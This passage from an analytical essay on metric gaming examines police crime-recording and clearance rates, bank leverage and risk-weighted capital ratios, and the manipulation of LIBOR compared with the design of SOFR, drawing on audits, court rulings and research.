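The FBI's newer reporting system, to which it formally moved in 2021, improves on the old one by requiring agencies to separate exceptional clearances from arrests and give a reason for each. At the time of the investigation, however, the system didn't track "unfounded" cases, which police have judged false or baseless and which are dropped from the count of crimes. Prince William County in Virginia had no unfounded rape cases in the federal data for 2016, but its own records listed nearly 40% of rape cases as unfounded. Police could no longer report exceptional clearances together with arrests, but they could still remove cases from the count by classifying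 them as unfounded.

### Crimes that police don't record

In 2014 HMIC tested the denominator of the clearance rate, recorded crime, by checking whether police had recorded a sample of 6,880 crimes reported to all 43 forces in England and Wales. Police had not recorded 19% of them, which HMIC scaled up to more than 800,000 crimes a year. The figure was 33% for violence and 26% for sexual offences. If police cleared none of the unrecorded crimes, a published clearance rate of 30% would mean that they had cleared only 24% of reported crimes, or 20% for violence.

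Police can also cancel a recorded crime if they find that it never happened. HMIC reviewed 3,246 of these decisions and judged 664 wrong, including over 200 that concerned rapes. Some forces investigated first and recorded later. The rules gave officers up to 72 hours to record a crime, which is long enough to get a good idea of how hard a case will be to clear.

HMIC mostly blamed weak supervision and poor knowledge of the rules rather than gaming. *Victims let down by poor crime-recording* makes clear that the inspection was not an inquiry into police integrity. Inspectors looked for hard evidence of dishonest recording under performance pressure and found relatively little. Officers made many allegations in an online survey, but none came forward with firm evidence. Still, several forces accepted that chasing targets had distorted their recording in the past. Ignorance and gaming can produce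 the same missing crimes, so an audit that counts errors can't easily distinguish them.

These failures happened despite a national standard, in force since 2002, that was designed to remove discretion. It required officers to record a crime if the victim's account indicated that it probably happened, whatever their own opinion of the evidence. Many officers thought the rule took away their judgement and created needless paperwork. Twelve years later, about one crime in five was still missing from the records, so the rule evidently wasn't enough without regular checks.

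In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority removed the official quality mark from police-recorded crime data because the data no longer met the required standard, according to The Week's *Police not recording one in five crimes, claims watchdog*. James Patrick, a Metropolitan Police officer, had said that massaging the figures was common knowledge in every force.

### New York and Washington

In the early 1990s the New York police introduced Compstat, a management system that holds local commanders accountable for crime figures in their areas. The criminologists John Eterno and Eli Silverman later surveyed retired New York commanders, and many reported that pressure to cut crime had led to manipulated reports. Retired officers can speak freely, but those with a grievance may be more likely to reply, and their memories can't show how much the manipulation changed the totals. After whistleblowers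 made similar claims, the department commissioned an independent review, which in 2013 recommended stronger internal oversight.

Washington's police adopted parts of Compstat from 2002, and their figures became a national political issue in 2025. President Trump cited what he called fake crime numbers when he took temporary control of the force that August. In December the Republican-led House Oversight Committee accused the police chief, Pamela Smith, of pressuring commanders to report less crime. *Oversight Committee Releases Bombshell Report* (House Oversight Committee, 2025) describes interviews with eight current and former district commanders, who said she pushed for lesser charges that the department leaves out of its public figures. Smith denied wrongdoing. The committee's Democrats replied that the commanders had all testified to a significant fall in crime since 2023 (Lybrand, *13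 DC police officers placed on leave following probe*, CNN, 2026).

Federal prosecutors also found that police had misclassified a significant number of reports in ways that made crime look lower. Neither the prosecutors nor the committee found grounds to charge anyone, according to Associated Press' *Washington crime stats system experienced a ‘systemic breakdown’ of internal controls* (2026). After an internal investigation, the department announced in May 2026 that 13 officers were on leave. A lawyer for one of them said the investigation was wrongly including some officers and that revising reports was common practice.

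The D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department’s Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026) examines the narrower question of whether the department had controls that would catch a false figure. It reports that the department disbanded its independent review unit around 2013 and never replaced it. The unit's staff worked outside the patrol chain of command and could send a report back if the offence didn't match the facts. With the unit gone, authorised users could change the offence on an approved report without a second approval or notice to the officer who wrote it. The software logged these edits, but no unit routinely read the logs.

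In August 2025, a supervisor who believed that three calls concerned the same event told a dispatcher to log them under one number. The calls concerned three separate burglaries, and the department corrected the record only because the dispatcher questioned the instruction. Some staff told the inspectors that supervisors had influenced classifications to fit the crime trends they wanted. The inspector general found no fraud, but did not try to establish whether the published figures were accurate. The report is therefore much stronger evidence that manipulation was easy than that it was widespread.

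The police accepted all five recommendations but refused one element of them, a comparison of emergency calls with the resulting crime reports. They argued that call operators aren't trained in the criminal code and that an officer at the scene will naturally classify an incident differently. The inspector general agreed that a mismatch isn't necessarily an error, but still wanted a periodic comparison to find calls missing from the crime figures. The inspector general has the better argument, because a separate agency keeps the call records and a supervisor who wants to report fewer burglaries can't quietly edit them.

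### Homicides, victim surveys and harm indices

Police record homicides too, but hiding one is much harder because doctors and death registries keep their own records. Corey Rayburn Yung, a law professor quoted by ProPublica, points out that murder figures can be checked against health statistics and robbery figures against insurance data. Rape has no comparable outside check, and many victims never report it.

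Washington's homicides fell from 274 in 2023 to 187 in 2024 and 128 in 2025, according to Straight Arrow News' *Top DC police brass on leave after crime stat controversy*. A 53% fall is very hard to produce by reclassifying deaths, so it supports the police claim that the worst violence had declined. Even homicide counts depend on definitions. For 2025, the department's public website listed 126 homicides and the FBI's system listed 116, and the inspector general considered each count correct under its own method.

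The homicide count excludes nearly all crime, including most violence. IBTimes UK's *'We Haven't Had a Murder in a Long Time'* (2026) reported that Washington recorded about 26% fewer homicides in 2026 than in the same period of 2025, but 36% more assaults with a dangerous weapon. Assaults may have increased, or officers may have stopped downgrading them once so many investigators were watching. The homicide count can't be used to tell which explanation is right, so it is a good check on the overall trend in lethal violence but a weak one on everything else.

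The Crime Survey for England and Wales, a victim survey, asks people about their experience of crime, including crimes they didn't report. A chief constable can't change the result by telling officers what to record, and would have to influence a large number of respondents instead. However, the survey can't interview murder victims, and it mainly covers crimes against households. The Crime Prevention Website's *HMIC publishes its report on crime recording* says that many criminologists have criticised the survey's accuracy. Victim surveys also don't show whether the police solved the crimes, so researchers can use them to check the number of crimes but not the number of clearances.

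A crime harm index is meant to fix a different weakness of plain counts, which give a shoplifting and a stabbing equal weight. The Cambridge Crime Harm Index, for example, multiplies each offence by the days in prison that sentencing guidelines give as a starting point. The police don't set these weights, but they usually record and classify the crimes. If a serious assault has a weight of 1,000 and a minor one has a weight of 10, recording a serious assault as minor lowers the index by 990, as much as preventing 99 minor assaults, but doesn't change a plain count. The index therefore has better coverage but gives police a much stronger reason to downgrade crimes. HMIC found that English and Welsh forces had classified 96% of recorded crimes correctly, but that doesn't establish how they would behave if a harm index determined their budgets.

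### Which cases police pursue

Even with better records, police can choose their work to suit the metric. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick argued in *Justice Without Trial* (1966) that a focus on clearance rates leads police to pursue clearances rather than investigate impartially. For example, a suspect who admits to 20 old burglaries can clear them all, while weeks of work on one difficult case may clear a single crime or none. Detectives therefore have a reason to bargain for confessions, and the suspect has a reason to confess to burglaries that someone else committed.

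Even if every confession is true, the clearance rate rewards police more for an offender who confesses to many crimes than for one who is dangerous. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a similar effect for teachers paid by test scores. The police incentive is particularly bad for victims whose complaints look weak at first, because their cases take a lot of work to clear. If officers don't record these cases, the victims may also lose the help to which a crime record entitles them.

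### When the clearance rate is usable

The clearance rate is most trustworthy when someone other than the police records the denominator, the number of crimes. A death registry can do this for murders, and an insurer can for some thefts. Emergency call logs are a rougher substitute because one crime can produce several calls and many calls involve no crime. A reviewer could still take a random sample of calls that led to no crime report and ask the callers what happened.

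The definition of "cleared" should also be narrow. The headline figure could include only crimes for which police have charged someone and sent the case to court, with exceptional clearances published separately by reason. Police could respond by charging people on weak evidence, but publishing the share of charges that prosecutors later drop would make that easier to spot.

Finally, outsiders need to audit a random sample of files, including complaints that police didn't record, cancelled or called unfounded. HMIC's sample averaged 160 reports per force. With simple random sampling and an error rate of 19%, this gives a margin of error of about six percentage points, which is too wide to rank most forces. Cutting the margin to two points would take about 1,500 reports per force, or roughly 64,000 nationally. HMIC considered it impractical and unaffordable to run an audit large enough to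 compare forces reliably. But smaller audits can still deter gaming if officers don't know which files the auditors will choose and mistakes have consequences.

A murder clearance rate can be fairly hard to game, because the deaths are hard to hide and the exceptional clearances are few enough to check one by one. Police have much more control over how many rapes are recorded and how many are counted as cleared, so a high clearance rate for rape is weak evidence on its own that a force is solving cases. Comparing arrests and charges with all reported rapes, including those later called unfounded, would be much more informative.

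## Bank capital: the leverage ratio and risk weights

A bank's equity is what it owns minus what it owes. Losses reduce equity first, so a bank with plenty of it can make bad loans and still repay its depositors. Shareholders usually want less equity, because the bank can then make the same loans with less of their money. Regulators set a minimum, but the equity a bank needs depends on how much its assets could lose, which nobody can observe directly.

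The *leverage ratio* is equity divided by total assets, regardless of their risk. A bank with equity of 5 and assets of 100 has a leverage ratio of 5%. The *risk-weighted capital ratio* is equity divided by risk-weighted assets. To calculate these, the bank multiplies each asset by a weight, such as 0% for some government bonds and 100% for a corporate loan, and adds up the results. If the average weight is 50%, the same bank has risk-weighted assets of 50 and a ratio of 5/50, or 10%.

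Now suppose the bank calculates the weights with its own model, and a revised model lowers the average to 35%. The bank's loans and equity haven't changed, so its leverage ratio stays at 5%, but its risk-weighted ratio rises to 5/35, or 14.3%. To reach 14.3% at the old weights, the bank would have to raise 2.14 of new equity, increasing its equity by 43%.

The leverage ratio has the opposite weakness. If the bank sells 20 of government bonds, which have a risk weight of 0%, and lends the money to companies at a risk weight of 100%, its risk-weighted assets rise from 50 to 70 and its risk-weighted ratio falls to 7.1%. The leverage ratio is still 5%, and the bank now earns more interest.

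### How banks came to estimate their own weights

Regulators agreed the first international capital rules, Basel I, in 1988. *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a Bank of England speech, describes a 30-page document with five risk weights, which a bank could apply with pen and paper. Corporate loans had a weight of 100% and mortgages 50%, whoever the borrower was. According to *Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2014), critics thought these weights encouraged banks to keep the riskiest loans in each category, because those were likely to pay the most and needed no extra equity.

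Basel II, agreed in 2004, tied the weights more closely to risk. With a regulator's approval, a bank could sort its borrowers into grades, estimate how likely those in each grade were to default within a year, and put the estimates into a formula. The formula is designed to require enough capital to cover losses in 999 years out of 1,000.

This improved coverage, but it also gave discretion to the bank, which benefits from a low estimate. Haldane and Madouros estimate that the number of calculations for a large bank rose from single figures to several million. Credit risk models typically used 20 to 30 years of data, barely enough to include one full crisis cycle. An outsider would find it very hard to tell cautious estimates from flattering ones.

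### Which ratio predicted failure

Haldane and Madouros looked at about 100 banks that had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006, 37 of which failed or needed government intervention in the crisis that followed. Before the crisis, those 37 had leverage ratios that were on average 1.2 percentage points lower than the survivors', a statistically significant difference, but their risk-weighted ratios were not significantly different. In a regression with both ratios, only the leverage ratio helped predict failure.

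Aikman and colleagues extended the test to 11 indicators and 116 large banks in 25 countries. Of these banks, 42 failed. For each indicator, they found the cut-off that best separated the failures from the survivors, and scored it by the share of failures it caught and the share of survivors it wrongly flagged. The best cut-off for the leverage ratio was 4.15%, which caught 74% of the failures and wrongly flagged 35% of the survivors. For seven of the indicators, the table gives the first share minus the second, which would be 1 for a perfect indicator.

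| Indicator | Sign of failure | Share caught minus false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | below 4.15% | 0.40 |
| Market value of equity / total assets | below 10.14% | 0.40 |
| Wholesale funding | above $177 billion | 0.40 |
| Retail loans / retail deposits | above 1.42 | 0.34 |
| Market value of equity / risk-weighted assets | below 16.82% | 0.30 |
| Risk-weighted capital ratio | below 8.72% | 0.22 |
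| Net stable funding ratio | below 1.02 | 0.14 |

Wholesale funding is money that banks raise from other financial institutions and markets, and lenders tend to withdraw it quickly in a panic. The net stable funding ratio measures the same risk in a more elaborate way, with separate weights for different kinds of funding and assets, but it did much worse than the simple amount of wholesale funding.

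These results are weaker evidence about internal models than people often assume. Aikman and colleagues point out that banks were still reporting their 2006 ratios under Basel I, which used a handful of fixed weights. The risk-weighted ratio's poor performance therefore can't be evidence that banks gamed the Basel II models, though Haldane and Madouros present their test as one of complex, model-based regulation. It suggests that even crude weights made the ratio less informative, perhaps because the crisis hit some assets that the rules treated as fairly safe. The researchers also chose the cut-offs after the crisis, when they knew which banks had failed.

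The result was the opposite for smaller banks. Haldane and Madouros ran the same comparison on about 8,500 American banks with federal deposit insurance, 442 of which had failed since 2007. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, but the leverage ratio on its own did not.

With both ratios in the regression, a higher leverage ratio was associated with *more* failures. The leverage ratio divided by the risk-weighted ratio is the average risk weight, so if two banks have the same risk-weighted ratio, the one with the higher leverage ratio has the higher average risk weight.Riskier assets, as measured by the weights, therefore went with more failures, which suggests that the weights did contain useful information about risk for these banks.

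Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations. Risk may be easier to measure at small, simple banks. Or the leverage ratio may have become less informative because American banks already had to meet a minimum and responded by buying riskier assets, which would be an example of Goodhart's law. They lean towards the first explanation, but there is some evidence for the second. Aikman and colleagues found that the leverage ratio also did relatively badly for the American banks in their sample. Those banks were all large, so simplicity can't explain the result, though there were few of them.

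Other studies also find both ratios useful. *Capital Ratios as Predictors of Bank Failure* (Estrella, Park and Peristiani, 2000) used American data from 1988 to 1993. The leverage ratio predicted failure about as well as the risk-weighted ratio one or two years ahead, but the risk-weighted ratio tended to predict better over longer periods. This makes sense if low equity shows that a bank is already in trouble, while risky loans take years to go bad. *Predicting bank failures* (Yang, 2016) studied 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that the leverage ratio was the better predictor for large banks, while both ratios mattered for smaller ones.

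The level of the requirement may matter more than the choice of ratio. Durand, Le Quang and Vialfont (2023), in *Are Basel III requirements up to the task?*, applied machine learning to American bank failures from 2000 to 2018 and concluded that the current international minimums are too low. Haldane and Madouros estimated that the largest banks would have needed leverage ratios above 7% to guard against failure in the crisis. The international minimum is 3%, which lets a bank borrow 97% of what it lends.

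### More indicators and longer memories

A richer model can also do worse for purely statistical reasons. Bank supervisors commonly look at capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. Haldane and Madouros fitted a model with all five indicators to random samples of American banks, then used it to predict failures among the rest. With samples of 100 banks, the full model did worse than any one of the indicators alone, and worse than assuming that every bank was equally likely to fail. With 1,000 banks, it did better than that assumption but still worse than a single measure of liquidity. The full model had more numbers to estimate, so chance patterns in the sample could distort its predictions more.

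Aikman and colleagues found a similar problem with risk weights in a simulation. They took default rates on corporate bonds from 1920 to 2011, reshuffled them in ten-year blocks to create many artificial histories, and calculated how much capital each set of rules would have required for a typical British bank's corporate loans. The model-based rules estimated default probabilities from the previous five years, so after a calm period they required very little capital, just before losses returned. Losses exceeded capital about ten times as often as the 1-in-1,000 target under these rules, but never under the fixed weights.

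The fixed weights required more capital on average, which gave them an advantage. But one set of fixed weights still did better than the model after the researchers scaled it down to the same average capital. The model did better for the very riskiest loans, but it required two to three times as much capital.

The researchers fixed much of the problem with a simple limit, which stopped the model from using any default probability below half its historical average. For all but the riskiest loans, losses then never exceeded capital, and the banks generally needed less capital than under the fixed weights. Nobody in the simulation was trying to lower the requirement, so the results probably understate how much a real bank's model needs such a limit.

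### A short decision tree

Aikman and colleagues also combined indicators in a *fast-and-frugal tree*, a short series of yes-or-no questions in which an answer can settle the matter at once. Doctors have used a similar tree to decide which patients with suspected heart trouble need intensive care. The version for banks has four questions:

1. Is the leverage ratio below 4.1%? If so, the bank gets a red flag.
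2. Is the market value of equity below 16.8% of risk-weighted assets? If so, it gets a red flag.
3. Is wholesale funding below $177 billion? If so, it gets a green flag.
4. Are retail loans more than 1.4 times retail deposits? If so, it gets a red flag, and otherwise a green one.

The Swiss bank UBS had a leverage ratio of 1.7% at the end of 2006, so the decision tree gives it a red flag at the first question. UBS's other figures looked good, and a regression would have weighed them against its thin equity. The tree doesn't let good figures offset a failed test, which is also why a veto is harder to game than a weighted sum. The tree misses the American bank Wachovia, which passed both capital tests and had plenty of deposits, but also had very large exposures to subprime mortgages.

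Overall, the tree caught 82% of the failures and wrongly flagged 50% of the survivors. The leverage ratio alone caught 74% and wrongly flagged 35%, which is better if both kinds of error matter equally. The tree is preferable only if missing another 1% of failures is at least nearly twice as bad as wrongly flagging another 1% of survivors. That may well be true of large banks, given what a crisis costs.

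To compare trees with regressions, the researchers fitted both to a random 70% of the banks and tested them on the rest, repeating this 1,000 times. With four indicators, the regression beat a tree built by an algorithm but not the tree above, which the researchers had built by judgement. Without wholesale funding as an indicator, the algorithm's tree tended to beat the regression. Even this test somewhat overstates the accuracy of all the methods, because the researchers had chosen indicators that worked well in the same crisis.

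It would be risky to assume that the tree can't be gamed. A bank that passes the capital tests gets a green flag if its wholesale funding is $176 billion, however it uses the money. If regulators used this rule, banks just above the funding threshold would have a strong reason to cut their funding on the reporting date. The researchers intended the tree only as an illustration and expect supervisors to use judgement as well. They also argue that gaming is easier to spot under a simple rule than in a complicated model, which seems right, but they don't test it.

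### Gaming the risk weights

Stronger evidence of gaming comes from individual loans. After Basel II, German banks moved their loans to internal models in stages, so *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2016) could compare loans under the models with loans still under the older rules. Actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks had predicted. Loans made under the models had lower risk weights than the others but defaulted more often.

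Bad luck or poor data could explain estimates that are too low, particularly because the period included a financial crisis. But the banks also charged higher interest on the loans made under the models, which suggests that they knew these loans were riskier while giving the regulator lower estimates of the risk.

Haldane and Madouros also proposed exposing flattering estimates by having banks in different countries calculate capital for the same hypothetical portfolio. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, made a similar comparison with real borrowers, using syndicated loans. In these loans, several banks lend to one borrower together, so each has to estimate the same borrower's chance of default. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. Honest disagreement would also produce different estimates, but it doesn't obviously explain why the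 lower ones came from the banks that most needed a better capital ratio.

Both studies show that the errors favored the banks and that changing an estimate was much cheaper than raising equity, but neither shows how much of the general fall in risk weights came from gaming.

### Gaming the leverage ratio

A bank can shrink for a day to raise its leverage ratio, though it can't easily lower its total assets on paper. This temporary shrinking is called *window dressing*. Much of a large bank's balance sheet may consist of repos, which are very short loans secured on bonds. If the bank with assets of 100 lets 20 of these expire just before the end of the quarter and repays what it borrowed to fund them, its assets fall to 80 and its leverage ratio rises to 6.25%. It can start lending again the next morning.

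Munyan (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage in the Repo Market*, found that banks from outside the United States withdrew an average of $170 billion from one part of the American repo market at each quarter-end. European banks generally reported their leverage ratios as of the last day of the quarter, while large American banks had to use daily averages. Under a daily average, shrinking by 20 for one day out of 90 would raise the example bank's ratio only from 5% to 5.01%. To raise it more, the bank would have to stay smaller for weeks and give up business.

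Regulators have long tried to prevent window dressing. According to Haldane and Madouros, American banks' quarterly returns became "call reports" in 1869 because the authorities called for them on surprise dates. Measuring the leverage ratio on a surprise date, or averaging it over time, makes it much harder to manipulate and adds almost no complexity.

Neither remedy stops a bank from buying riskier assets. Choi, Holcomb and Morgan (2018), in *Bank Leverage Limits and Regulatory Arbitrage*, studied the tighter leverage rule that American regulators finalised for the largest banks in 2014. These banks shifted towards riskier, higher-yielding securities compared with banks outside the rule, starting well before it took effect in 2018. Their overall risk did not increase, apparently because they also had more capital.

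### One ratio as a backstop to the other

Regulators now use both ratios because each catches problems the other misses. Suppose a bank must hold equity of at least 4% of its assets and at least 10% of its risk-weighted assets. With assets of 100 and an average risk weight of 50%, it needs equity of 5. If its model lowers the average weight to 35%, the risk-weighted rule requires only 3.5, but the leverage rule still requires 4, so lowering the weights further doesn't reduce the equity it needs. If the bank moves into risky loans and the average weight rises to 70%, the risk-weighted rule raises the requirement to 7.

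The leverage ratio works as a backstop because it matters only when the risk weights look too low, which in the example means an average weight below 40%. A bank below that level could add some risk without needing more equity. A higher leverage requirement therefore protects against bad models but also lets more banks add risk in this way.

Regulators can also set a floor on risk weights. Some European banks' models produced mortgage weights as low as 5%. The basic capital requirement is 8% of risk-weighted assets, so at that weight a bank would need only €400 of capital for a €100,000 mortgage. Aikman and colleagues, in the 2021 journal version of their paper, report that Sweden and Norway have introduced floors of 25% and 35%, which raise this to €2,000 and €2,800. A floor limits how much a bank can gain from its own estimates, much as giving less weight to movable data does.

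The final Basel III rules apply the same idea to the whole bank. Risk-weighted assets from internal models can't fall below 72.5% of what the regulators' standard weights would give. If the standard weights for the example bank average 60%, the floor is 43.5%. If the bank's own model gives 35%, the floor lowers its capital ratio from 14.3% to 11.5%. The European Union began phasing in the floor at 50% in January 2025, with 55% for 2026 and the full 72.5% due in 2030. At 55% the floor would be 33%, so the example bank could still use its own figure. In January 2025 the Bank of England postponed the British version by a year, to the start of 2027.

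The United States has moved in a different direction on each ratio. In November 2025 regulators relaxed the leverage rule for the largest banks, which had needed a buffer of 2% on top of the 3% minimum. ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies approve revised supplementary leverage ratio standards for largest banks* (2025) reports that the new buffer is half of a surcharge based on each bank's importance to the financial system. A bank with a surcharge of 2% therefore needs a leverage ratio of 4%, down from 5%. The rule took effect in April 2026.

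The regulators wanted the leverage ratio to be a backstop again. When the ratio sets a bank's capital requirement, the bank needs as much equity for a government bond as for a risky loan, which discourages it from trading in government bonds. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue final rule to modify certain regulatory capital standards* (2025) puts the rule's cut in required capital at less than 2% for the parent companies, though the cut is larger for the banks they own.

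The agencies decided against excluding certain government bonds from total assets, according to *Banking Agencies Ease Capital Requirements*. Britain already excludes deposits at the central bank. Excluding an asset is the same as giving it a risk weight of zero, and a regulator who excluded every asset that seemed safe would slowly recreate the risk weights of Basel I.

A lower backstop is less worrying if banks have less control over their own risk weights. In March 2026 the same agencies proposed to scrap the rules under which the largest American banks use internal models for their capital ratios. These banks currently calculate their risk-weighted ratio twice, once with standard weights and once with their models, and must meet the stricter result. According to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*, a single, more detailed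 set of standard weights would replace both calculations. If the agencies adopt this, a bank would have far less scope to lower its own weights, though it could still choose assets whose standard weights are too low. The new weights would still not be simple, since the proposals run to more than 1,500 pages.

Small American banks can opt out of risk weights if they meet a leverage ratio set well above the usual minimum. Regulators cut this required ratio from 9% to 8% from July 2026. FDIC, Federal Reserve Board and OCC's *Agencies finalize changes to enhance community bank leverage ratio* (2026) justifies the scheme mainly by its simplicity and lower burden, which are reasonable aims for a bank with few staff. But in the crisis data, the leverage ratio predicted failure well for very large banks and poorly for small American ones. The banks with the riskiest loans also have the most to gain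 from choosing a ratio that ignores risk.

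## Interest-rate benchmarks: from LIBOR to SOFR

Many loans and other financial contracts have an interest rate that moves with the market. The contract ties its rate to a benchmark, a published figure that neither side is supposed to control. For decades the most important benchmark was the London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, which estimated what large banks paid to borrow from one another without collateral. *Robust Benchmark Design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2014) cites an estimate that $200 trillion in contracts were linked to it. The banks that supplied the numbers for LIBOR gained or lost by the result, as do banks that estimate their own risk weights.

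### Averaging what banks said

Each day a panel of banks answered the question "At what rate could you borrow funds", assuming they asked for and accepted offers from other banks in a reasonable size just before 11 a.m. Mondaq's *UK Supreme Court Quashes LIBOR and EURIBOR Convictions* gives the full wording. A bank didn't have to borrow anything at the rate it submitted. The administrator dropped the highest and lowest answers and averaged the rest (a *trimmed average*).

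Suppose 16 banks submit rates one basis point (0.01 percentage points) apart, from 3.01% to 3.16%. The administrator drops the four lowest and four highest and averages the remaining eight, 3.05% to 3.12%, to get 3.085%. Now suppose the bank at 3.05% submits 3.20% instead. The administrator discards this quote, but it pushes 3.13% out of the top four and into the middle eight. The benchmark is now the average of 3.06% to 3.13%, which is 3.095%, one basis point higher.

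The table compares three ways of combining the same 16 quotes.

| What the banks do | Plain average | Trimmed average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All quote honestly | 3.085% | 3.085% | 3.085% |
| One bank goes from 3.05% to 3.20% | 3.094% | 3.095% | 3.095% |
| One bank goes from 3.05% to 5.00% | 3.207% | 3.095% | 3.095% |
| The five lowest banks all quote 5.00% | 3.701% | 3.364% | 3.135% |

Trimming limits the damage from one absurd quote, but it doesn't protect against a modest lie, and here it does very slightly worse than a plain average. It also depends on the banks acting separately. If five of them collude, the administrator discards only four of the false quotes and the fifth goes into the average. The median moves much less in that case, although it still moves by five basis points.

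### What the investigators found

One basis point on a $10 billion contract is worth $1 million a year, or $250,000 for a three-month payment. The LIBOR published on one day usually fixed the whole payment, so a trader with a position that size had a strong interest in that morning's quotes.

The first large settlements came in 2012, with Barclays in June and UBS in December. Duffie and Dworczak describe two motives that investigators found for false submissions. Some banks understated their borrowing costs to look healthier, especially during the financial crisis. Others moved their quotes for many years to profit from contracts linked to LIBOR. In December 2006 a trader in New York told the employee who submitted his bank's rate that he "would like setting to be as low as possible" the following Monday. By February 2017 one American regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, had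 fined dealers $5.29 billion for manipulating LIBOR and several other benchmarks.

No averaging rule could have dealt with the first motive, which was to look healthy. The administrator published each bank's quote under its name, so a bank could look healthier by lowering its own quote, whether or not the average moved. One proposal was to publish the individual quotes after a three-month delay.

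### When a submission is false

The criminal cases show how hard it is to say what counts as manipulating an opinion. Tom Hayes, a former UBS trader, received a 14-year sentence in 2015 for conspiracy to defraud, later cut to 11. Carlo Palombo, formerly of Barclays, received four years in 2019 over EURIBOR, a similar benchmark for the euro. The UK Supreme Court unanimously quashed both convictions in *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025).

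Hayes admitted asking for submissions that would help his trading, but said he only wanted submitters to choose a helpful number from the range of rates at which the bank could have borrowed. The trial judge told the jury that, as a matter of law, a rate was not a genuine answer if the bank had given any thought to its commercial advantage. The Supreme Court held that this was wrong. A bank had to weigh several sources of data to answer the LIBOR question, and usually more than one figure was defensible. A submission was false only if it was not the submitter's real opinion, and that was a question of fact for the jury.

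The court said there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes, and it did not find him innocent. However, the Serious Fraud Office will not seek a retrial, according to LexisNexis' *UK Supreme Court quashes Hayes and Palombo LIBOR/Euribor convictions for jury misdirection* (2025). The office's investigation had produced nine convictions, and Mishcon de Reya's *Criminal proceedings/matters concluded* (2025) reports that five more may be unsafe.

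The legal point matters for metric design because a trader can gain a lot within the defensible range. If the bank at 3.05% could honestly have submitted any rate up to 3.08%, choosing 3.08% raises the trimmed average by 0.375 basis points. That is worth about $94,000 for one payment on the $10 billion contract, and it would be very hard to prove from the submitted rate alone that anyone had lied.

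### A benchmark made from loans

The Financial Conduct Authority phased out LIBOR, which was no longer in use by 2024. Its main replacement for dollar contracts is the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, or SOFR, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates from overnight loans secured on US Treasury securities. These loans are repos, the same kind that banks use to shrink their balance sheets at the end of a quarter. The New York Fed sorts the loans from the lowest rate to the highest and adds up their dollar amounts until it reaches half the total. SOFR is the rate at that point, called the *volume-weighted median*.

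On 13 March 2026 SOFR was 3.65%, based on loans of $3,164 billion, according to the New York Fed's *Secured Overnight Financing Rate Data* (2026). A quarter of the volume was at 3.71% or more. If the loans between 3.65% and 3.71% were spread evenly, each basis point would cover about $132 billion. SOFR is a volume-weighted median, so adding loans above it moves the midpoint by only half their volume. Someone who wanted to raise SOFR by one basis point would therefore have to add about $264 billion of loans at 3.66% or higher.

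Overpaying by one basis point on $264 billion of loans costs about $73,000 for one night. One basis point on one day's interest is worth about $2,800 to the holder of the $10 billion contract, so the manipulation breaks even only if the contracts also total $264 billion. To move a three-month average of SOFR by one basis point, the borrower would have to do this every day for three months, whereas a LIBOR trader needed one email. A firm that already borrows heavily at rates below the median would need only half as much, since it could raise the rate on its existing loans, but that is still $132 billion.

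This calculation assumes that the manipulator loses the money. If two arms of the same bank lend to each other at an inflated rate, one arm gains what the other loses, so the bank loses nothing. Since November 2024 the New York Fed has excluded trades between affiliated institutions from the largest of the three market segments behind SOFR, according to Finadium's *NY Fed modifies SOFR methodology for cleared DVP repo*. Two separate banks could still trade at a false price and compensate each other privately, but they would have to trust each other and risk being caught.

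SOFR also still involves some judgement. Lenders sometimes accept a low rate to get a particular bond, and such a rate is a poor measure of the general cost of borrowing. Under its *Operating Policy*, the New York Fed therefore removes the 20% of volume with the lowest rates in the same segment, a fixed share that replaced a more variable adjustment. Staff can also exclude trades that look like errors. According to the New York Fed's *Statement of Compliance with the IOSCO Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2026), two employees must approve every such decision, a committee reviews the decisions afterwards, and the staff involved can't hold investments directly exposed to the rate. The New York Fed's own auditors checked these controls, but the people with discretion over SOFR still have much less to gain from it than the LIBOR banks did.

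### What SOFR leaves out

LIBOR was meant to reflect the risk that a bank might not repay. A SOFR lender holds Treasury securities as collateral, so the rate carries essentially no information about banks' credit risk. If lenders lose confidence in banks, the cost of unsecured borrowing can rise sharply while SOFR does not change. A bank that has promised a company a loan at SOFR plus 2% then earns the same margin over SOFR, though its own borrowing costs more. Under LIBOR, the company would have borne some of that increase.

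SOFR also responds to disturbances that have little to do with banks' creditworthiness. *SOFR futures volumes surge as overnight repo rates spike* reports that the benchmark overnight repo rate jumped to 5.25% on 17 September 2019.

There are too few unsecured loans between banks to support a benchmark based on actual transactions, though one would be useful. Unsecured overnight funding was $188 billion on 26 February 2026, according to FRED's *Overnight Bank Funding Volume (OBFRVOL)* (2026), while the loans behind SOFR totaled $3,262 billion. LIBOR also covered longer loans, such as three months, and Duffie and Dworczak describe the underlying interbank market as tiny compared with the contracts that depended on it. SOFR is harder to game partly because it measures something different, so users who need to track bank credit risk have lost a metric that was at least meant to reflect it.

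### How much weight should a trade get?

Duffie and Dworczak ask how an administrator should weight trades when some of the traders hold contracts linked to the benchmark. Let *R* be the trader's exposure, meaning what the trader gains if the benchmark rises by one unit. A trade of size *s* gets a weight *f*(*s*). If the trader distorts its price by *z*, the benchmark moves by *f*(*s*)*z* and the trader gains *R f*(*s*)*z*. The loss on the trade is γ*sz*, where γ is the cost per unit of size and distortion. The *z* cancels, so manipulation pays whenever

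*R f*(*s*) > γ*s*.

If a benchmark gives every trade the same weight, a tiny trade moves it as much as a large one and costs almost nothing. Duffie and Dworczak mention a strategy attributed to oil traders, who would sell a small amount at a loss to push down a published price and then buy shiploads at that price. A robust benchmark must therefore give almost no weight to very small trades.

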